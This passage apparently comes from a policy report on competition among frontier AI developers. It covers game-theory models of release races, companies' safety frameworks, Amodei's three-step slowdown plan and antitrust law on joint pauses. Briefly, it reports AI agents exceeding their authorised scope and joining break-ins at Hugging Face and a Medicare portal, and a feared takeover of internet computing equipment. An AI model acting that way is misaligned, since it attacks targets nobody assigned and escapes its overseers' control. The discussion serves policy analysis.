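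Australia is now planning binding national rules, while Britain wants an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate one during his country's G20 presidency for world leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. He will need the consent of the United States and China, which are G20 members and host the leading developers. Neither signed the Paris call. They will probably agree most easily on principles, of which many already exist, and least easily on a common threshold for withholding a model.

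## Why competition works against shared release rules

A shared threshold for withholding a model would require each developer to accept delays that its rivals could exploit. Many employees and some chief executives of the leading companies want the industry to take more time over safety, but say that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can be true even if they are all sincere.

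### Two developers and a three-month test

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model of about the same ability. Each can release its model now or hold it for three months of testing. The numbers in this example are invented, and they show how much each outcome is worth to a developer, counting profit, reputation and the value it places on safety.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
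| A holds | 8 for A, 8 for B | 3 for A, 10 for B |
| A releases | 10 for A, 3 for B | 5 for A, 5 for B |

If A expects B to hold, A gets 8 by holding and 10 by releasing. If A expects B to release, A gets 3 by holding and 5 by releasing. Releasing is worth 2 more in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had held.

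A promise to hold doesn't by itself change A's decision, because A still gets 2 more by breaking it than by keeping it. A penalty can change the decision if A expects to lose more than 2 from it. With an expected penalty of 3, for example, A gets 8 by holding and 7 by releasing if B holds, and 3 by holding and 2 by releasing if B releases, so holding is better either way.

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 4 to deter a breach, and if they detect one in ten, it has to be above 20. Vague wording has the same effect as poor detection. In the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody could establish that a breach had happened, so even a large fine would have deterred very little.

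A and B have more reason to hold because they will face the same choice with their next models. Suppose B would respond to a breach by releasing early every time afterward. By breaching, A would gain 2 once, then lose 3 in every later round because it would get 5 instead of 8. Holding is then the better choice if there is more than a 40% chance of another round after each one. But a developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to care about later rounds.

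The example changes if a third developer, C, has signed nothing and releases immediately whatever the others do. C takes customers from both, and takes more from a developer with nothing new to sell. A joint hold might now be worth 6 to each instead of 8, a joint release 4 instead of 5, and releasing while the other holds 9 instead of 10. The benefit of holding together would fall from 3 to 2, while the gain from breaking the agreement would rise from 2 to 3, so the penalty for breaking it would have to be larger too.

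The public also gets less protection from the hold, because C's model may expose people to the same dangers. The hold protects them better if C's model is much weaker, and A and B can still use the three months to find faults in their own models. But A and B can't make C wait, just as OpenAI couldn't stop two students from rebuilding GPT-2.

### A model of the race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so a team can make up for low capability by dropping precautions. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking.

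The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing, at a cost of ε/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which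 gives

*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with μ = 1, where a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
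| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five generally increases the risk of disaster at both levels of enmity. The exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (high μ). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

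Less intuitively, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows everyone's capabilities, the leader is more careful the larger its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

This does not necessarily count against bodies that encourage developers to share information, because the model covers only information about capability. Teams in the model cannot check each other's precautions or learn better safety techniques. The Frontier Model Forum can therefore share jailbreaks without making this problem worse, but its warnings about new capabilities deserve more care because rivals can learn from them how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can undermine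 the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on several assumptions: there is a single race with one winner, precautions always slow a team down, only the winner's precautions matter, the teams can't make deals, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. The single prize is probably the least realistic of these for commercial AI, since a company that finishes second can still sell its model. The general finding that close races between hostile competitors are bad for safety carries over best.

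### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, were more optimistic in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that later entrants to a market often do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry.

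In their analysis, a developer cooperates if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *p* is how likely the developer thinks its rival is to cooperate. The other letters are the values of cooperating together (*a*), cooperating alone (*b*), defecting alone (*c*) and defecting together (*d*). In the two-developer example, these are 8, 3, 10 and 5. Cooperating (the left side) is then worth 3 + 5*p*, and defecting by releasing (the right side) is worth 5 + 5*p*. Releasing is better by 2 for every value of *p*, so even a developer that trusts its rival completely will release.

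Trust starts to matter once something else changes the payoffs. Suppose customers are wary of rushed models, so releasing alone is worth 7 instead of 10. The right side becomes 5 + 2*p*, and holding is better if *p* is above two-thirds. Meeting to convince each other of their good intentions could then decide what the companies do, which it could not have done with the original payoffs.

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table applies these factors to a body, such as Partnership on AI, that can bring companies together but has no power over them.

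| Factor | Change in the example | What a convening body can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Arrange meetings and collect comparable reports | Confirm claims about models it has no right to inspect |
| Shared upside | The 8 for holding together rises | Organise joint safety research, so that a hold achieves more | Make customers pay more for a tested model |
| Low exposure | The 3 for holding alone rises | Propose short holds that start at the same time | Compensate a company for lost customers |
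| Low advantage | The 10 for releasing alone falls | Publicly criticise a company that breaks ranks | Fine the company or keep its model off the market |
| Shared downside | The 5 for releasing together falls | Publish evidence of the harm when everyone rushes | Make companies pay for harm to outsiders |

The body has the most influence over what companies believe and the least over what they earn. Changing beliefs can be enough if companies have underestimated a danger. For example, if both developers realise that releasing together is worth only 2, a developer whose rival releases does better by holding back, which is worth 3. But a company that already understands the danger and still expects to gain from releasing needs a different incentive to hold back.

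The paper proposed four measures. Companies and others should correct false beliefs, such as the idea that developers' interests conflict more than they do. Developers should work together on research problems, including safety tests and defences against misuse. They should also open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably a little at a time, so that no developer risks much before others have responded. The fourth measure is to reward high standards, for example with early access to new computing hardware, and to penalise low ones, for example with public criticism or fines.

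Experience in other industries suggests that the fourth measure is the hardest to do without. Askell and colleagues compared two self-regulation schemes in the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. No such regulator would oversee the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

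*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a way to keep developers from falling behind when they report a problem. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. But these rivals would have to stop because of a fault in somebody else's model, and a company confident in its own safeguards would probably object.

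### Rules that depend on what rivals do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

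One reasonable argument for this clause is that if attackers can already use an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a similar one may inconvenience customers without stopping many attacks. But the clause has the same weakness as the marginal risk test. If every developer adopted it, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules, and each company could truthfully claim to be more careful than the worst. OpenAI would also be judging the effect of a change that benefited it.

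Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause if the company's safeguards were not ready. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would be less able to do safety research. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

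This is the exposure problem in Askell and colleagues' list. Anthropic itself gave competitors as a reason, which is better evidence of competitive pressure than suspicious timing would be. The company may also be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but its old promise had been useful because it didn't depend on anyone else. A promise that applies only to a company with a large lead has the least effect in a close race, which is where the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

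Late safety reports, such as Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weaker evidence. OpenAI launched its research agent Deep Research on 2 February 2025, at first only for its most expensive subscription, and the system card is dated 25 February. Neither delay proves that the company skipped tests, but both companies launched without waiting for the report to be ready.

### Developers that held back alone

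Several developers have held back models without an agreement, which one would not expect from the simple example. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. No shared rule required OpenAI to shelve it, and Anthropic had just released a new model.

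The likely explanation is that an early release would have been worth much less to OpenAI than the 10 in the example. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in so soon after the one at Hugging Face would have badly damaged OpenAI. Competition does less harm to safety when a bad release would also hurt the developer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that served customers well but endangered other people.

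Anthropic has delayed training as well as release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei, its chief executive, said that no safety incident had prompted the postponement, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

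When a company reports a delay, outsiders can't confirm the original date or decide when the work is good enough. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, made this objection, though its author believed that Anthropic really had delayed something. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

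The post also pointed out that Anthropic had continued to sell new products, including two models released on 9 November, but a company can be careful with its most dangerous model and still sell others. Amodei has written that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of its lead. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, but a four-month delay probably reduced the lead at least somewhat.

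### What customers, courts and reputation add

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers hold companies in established industries responsible for more of the harm they cause. AI developers face weaker forms of the same pressures.

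Customers can reward a safe product only if they can recognise one. A bank can notice that a model makes errors in its accounts, but it can't easily find out whether the same model would help someone attack a water company. It may also have little reason to care, because the water company would suffer the damage. Customers therefore give developers a strong incentive to build reliable models, but a much weaker one to prevent misuse that harms other people.

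Liability law could make the developer pay for harm to strangers, which would work like the penalty in the example. But the victim has to show who caused the harm, which is difficult when many systems contribute to it, as with declining trust in online information. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, and he argues that complying with an AI law should not excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care.

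Reputation has a more direct effect on hiring. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning that it tries to set an example that market pressure will make other companies follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He found that after a few recruits did this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

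That is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but the account comes from Amodei, whose strategy it supports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. The mechanism also works best for practices that candidates can see, and they can't see how well a company guards its weights. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

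Investors have given no clear signal. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the stock.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up so much that no one could understand or control the results.

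The statement's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down if it becomes necessary, but they don't call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they disagree on other questions, and this narrow request probably made it easier for so many of them to sign. The request doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown or who would order one.

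The signatories gave the prisoner's dilemma as their reason for involving the government. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, went further than the letter and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

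In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together until progress on safety caught up. They thought coordinated action was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter came five weeks after the employees had asked the government to make coordination possible.

### Amodei's three steps

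Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the general request into a plan on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that, within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

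He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices during training as well as before release.
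2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, and to verify them.

The first step deals with detection. In the two-developer example, an evaluator who could see every breach would reduce the necessary penalty from above 4 to just above 2 and help companies trust each other's promises. But detection doesn't supply the penalty or make anyone slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made this criticism at the time, noting that the only thing Anthropic had agreed to do on its own was let others watch it.

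The second step addresses the dilemma itself, and according to Infobae it would need an antitrust waiver from the US government. The third step deals with developers outside the agreement, like C in the example. Amodei suggested an international limit on how fast AI improves itself, which he considered barely possible. He compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check how a company uses its own model.

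Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the general idea but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a joint hold on release would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal, since both involved unreleased models. It could also give the companies a growing private advantage over everyone else.

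### Objections from Meta, Washington and Beijing

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who objects to delaying releases, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. A company can therefore hold back a model without an agreement, but this example doesn't show that companies will do so whenever the public needs them to, particularly when the danger is mainly to people outside the company.

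President Trump also rejected the slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quoted him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, the United States is in the position of developer A, and slowing down alone means losing to China. Amodei partly shares the concern. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models, so that China can't overtake American companies while they take more care.

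These protections make his third step harder. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. State media would probably have objected to any plan from an American company, but the chip limits gave the objection some basis. Under the plan, China would accept common limits while the United States continued to restrict China's access to technology. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether they would gain anything by agreeing, as well as whether they could trust the other side.

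Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Estimates of that lead differ, and Axios reported concern among American companies and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models were closing it. The argument is weaker if the lead is small, because precautions that take months could use up most of it.

### How far the steps have got

The first step has progressed furthest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings,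 and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing part of one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded that neither company had given the full access it promised, though he still considered the arrangements valuable.

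Evaluators seem able to publish results that are awkward for developers. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. This finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down, and it also shows how far his own company has gone in the other direction. But METR had no authority to order Anthropic to change anything.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Warnings about accidents could be valuable, and exchanging them might gradually build trust. But the two governments have not agreed to limit the speed of development or to let each other inspect their companies.

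The second step has led to discussions about a standards authority, but no agreed limit on pace. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation instead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Companies would have to accept testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks or lacked safeguards to match its abilities.

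The remaining proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day version, which exempts safety and security work. The company decides what counts as safety work, so the exemption could become a loophole. As one would expect from the two-developer example, Anthropic will wait two weeks alone but will accept two or three months only if the law makes its competitors wait too.

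## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

AI developers that won't delay a release alone could agree to delay together, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete, and AI developers compete partly by releasing better models sooner. Most cooperation on safety is lawful, but the legal risk is greatest for agreements on when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one. Those agreements would also do the most to slow the race between developers.

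### Why a joint delay can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Taken literally, it would ban almost every contract, so the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies when two rivals agree to delay their models, even if the agreement is unwritten, but not when a company decides alone to delay its own.

Courts judge such agreements in two main ways. Some kinds, including price-fixing and dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*, meaning the court doesn't ask whether the agreement did any harm, and a good motive is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The challenger must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the challenger can reply that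 a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win under the rule of reason and almost always lose under the per se rule, so the choice of rule can decide the case.

An agreement between rivals to produce less is normally illegal per se if it serves no other joint project. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development this way, because the rule covers limits on the quality or pace of production as well as on quantity.

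Suppose developers A and B agree to hold back their finished models for three months. The agreement looks like a restriction on output, because their customers keep paying the same price for older models. It would be easier to defend if A and B spent the three months on tests that neither could run alone, because the delay would then be part of a real joint project. They would be safer still if they agreed to fund safety research together but each set its own release timetable. Holland & Knight expects the distinction between joint research and a joint timetable to matter to a court.

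### How courts treat safety as a defence

A court may refuse to weigh the lives an agreement might save against the competition it removes. In the 1970s, an American engineers' association barred its members from competing for work on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself harms the public.

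The Court was just as strict in 1990 with lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay. They had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The fees were low, and higher ones might have improved the defence poor people received, but the Court still held the boycott illegal per se.

Safety can still help a defendant if it also makes the product better for customers. A shared test that shows which models are reliable could make hospitals more willing to buy them, and a court could count that as a benefit to competition. This defence is weakest when the harm would fall on outsiders. Preventing an attack on a water company, for example, is harder to present as a benefit to competition because the people it protects aren't the developer's customers.

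### Forms of coordination, from low to high risk

The table applies these general rules to six kinds of cooperation. The ranking is approximate, because the details of an arrangement matter more than its name.

| Form | Legal risk | What lowers it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing guidance | Low | Anyone can comment, and each developer decides whether to follow it | Developers privately promise each other to follow it |
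| Sharing safety findings | Low for flaws and attacks, higher for new capabilities | An outside body removes business information before passing findings on | The findings reveal a rival's plans |
| Common test methods | Low to moderate | Open participation, and each developer decides how to act on its results | The tests favour the models of the companies that wrote them |
| A shared minimum standard for release | Moderate, or high if members must comply | Voluntary adoption, outside administration, and a cost that small rivals can afford | Developers that fail or stay out lose access to customers |
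| A joint release date | High | A joint test or repair that needs the time | The date only stops anyone from going first |
| A joint pause | Highest | A government orders the pause, so the companies don't have to agree on it | The pause has no end date or covers all development |

Sharing technical warnings has the firmest support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports. The statement is a poor guide to talks about release timing, investment in training or the pace of innovation, which are much closer to the decisions companies compete on.

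Sharing even technical data can create antitrust risk if rivals could use it to predict each other's plans. WilmerHale's *Ryan Danks, John O'Toole And Nancy Stephen Examine Antitrust Risks* (2026) describes two Justice Department cases on shared business data, against Agri Stats and RealPage. The cases suggest that officials now judge exchanges case by case and worry most about detailed, non-public information of strategic value. The settlements set requirements for combining data from different companies and letting it age before sharing. That approach would suit yearly incident statistics, but not a warning about a jailbreak, which is useful only if shared quickly. A body such as the Frontier Model Forum could remove launch dates and business plans from a warning and send the rest at once.

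Standards are usually lawful, but a dominant group can use them to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic tubing, a competing product. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the leading steel producer could not escape antitrust liability for this. Open participation lowers the risk only if the companies with the most to gain can't recruit enough voters to control the result.

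Voluntary adoption lowers the antitrust risk because a company that can ignore a standard hasn't given up its freedom to compete. Outside administration also helps, because specialists can examine each company's model without showing one company's plans to another. It doesn't remove the risk if the companies have promised each other to obey the administrator's decisions, since that promise is still an agreement between rivals.

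A joint timetable can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution, and of agreeing on dates for installing it. They settled without admitting that they had done so. If AI developers all agreed on a single date for introducing a safeguard, a developer with a better one might likewise have to wait for slower rivals.

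The features that make a joint hold effective also make it easier to attack in court. For the hold to work, A and B need a fixed date, a way to detect an early release and a penalty large enough to deter one. A plaintiff could use all three to prove that A and B had agreed to restrict output. A vague pledge without a penalty is much safer legally but would do little to change their decisions.

### What the existing protections leave exposed

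Private lawsuits make developers cautious even when officials approve of cooperation. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can recover three times the loss, plus legal costs, so damages over a product with millions of subscribers could be very large. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes. Congress and the two agencies offer several partial protections, but these suit joint research better than agreements to hold back.

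The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to use the rule of reason for the ventures it covers. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of their written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, not three times as much. Rival developers could use the law for a shared laboratory that tests defences against jailbreaks.

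AI developers probably couldn't use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to protect an agreement to pause. With narrow exceptions, the act excludes agreements on how members market their own products and agreements that restrict their research outside the venture. A hold on release would fall under the first exclusion and a limit on training under the second. Even developers who only shared a laboratory could lose an antitrust case under the rule of reason and have to pay actual damages.

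In 2004 Congress extended the law to organisations that develop voluntary standards by consensus. They qualify only if their procedures are open, balance the interests of those affected, and include due process and a right of appeal. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so if OpenAI's staff helped write a standard that unfairly excluded a competitor, OpenAI could still owe triple damages.

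A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable answer covers only the plan as described, and the department can later change its position. The answer also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though judges may find its reasoning persuasive. Developers would also need answers quickly, and a fast procedure is possible. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

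Informal encouragement from the government gives companies much less protection than a letter does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that officials had known about their programme and accepted it. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval would not have protected them. Developers at a White House meeting therefore can't assume that an official's presence makes their promises to each other lawful. The September accord is fairly safe because it covers each company's internal controls and doesn't set a common pace.

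### The European rules

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and doesn't eliminate competition. Companies can therefore cite the benefits of safety research more directly than in an American per se case, but they would still have to show why joint research required a joint delay.

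The European Commission applied Article 101 to a safety-related technology in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission objected only to the part of the carmakers' technical cooperation that held back competition.

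Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises few problems if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it and everyone can obtain it on fair terms. Coordinating through an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. Berger explains in *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI* that competitors using the same pricing algorithm will probably breach Article 101 even if they never agree with each other directly. By analogy, the Commission could object if rivals let a shared auditor set their release dates.

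### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported that they filed in federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

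The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow their development of AI. They say this happened mostly on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. They argue that subscribers lose money because slower improvement makes the service worth less than it would have been under competition.

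CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers, so the plaintiffs don't need to argue that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements.

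The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They give up little by accepting such requests, since the Supreme Court has long protected companies that lobby the government together.

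The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. Public support for the same idea isn't necessarily a commitment to carry it out. A 2007 Supreme Court ruling requires a complaint to contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. The same-day replies are better evidence than similar behaviour, but Musk doubted that research would slow at all, and the companies have announced no common limit on pace. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good the services would have been without the alleged agreement, and Anthropic's release of two more models on 9 November is likely to make that harder.

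SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge then denied SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law. Law360 still called the case a proposed class action, so the plaintiffs did not yet represent the other subscribers.

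Even if the companies win, the case gives them a reason to keep later discussions vague or avoid them, because it shows their lawyers that a public essay and a few approving replies can be enough to start a lawsuit within a week.

### The companies ask for an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government didn't need to take part in talks between developers but would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

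OpenAI's Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already spent several weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google, and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Altman and Amodei may both be right, because discussing safety is usually lawful without an exemption, while agreeing to slow down probably isn't.

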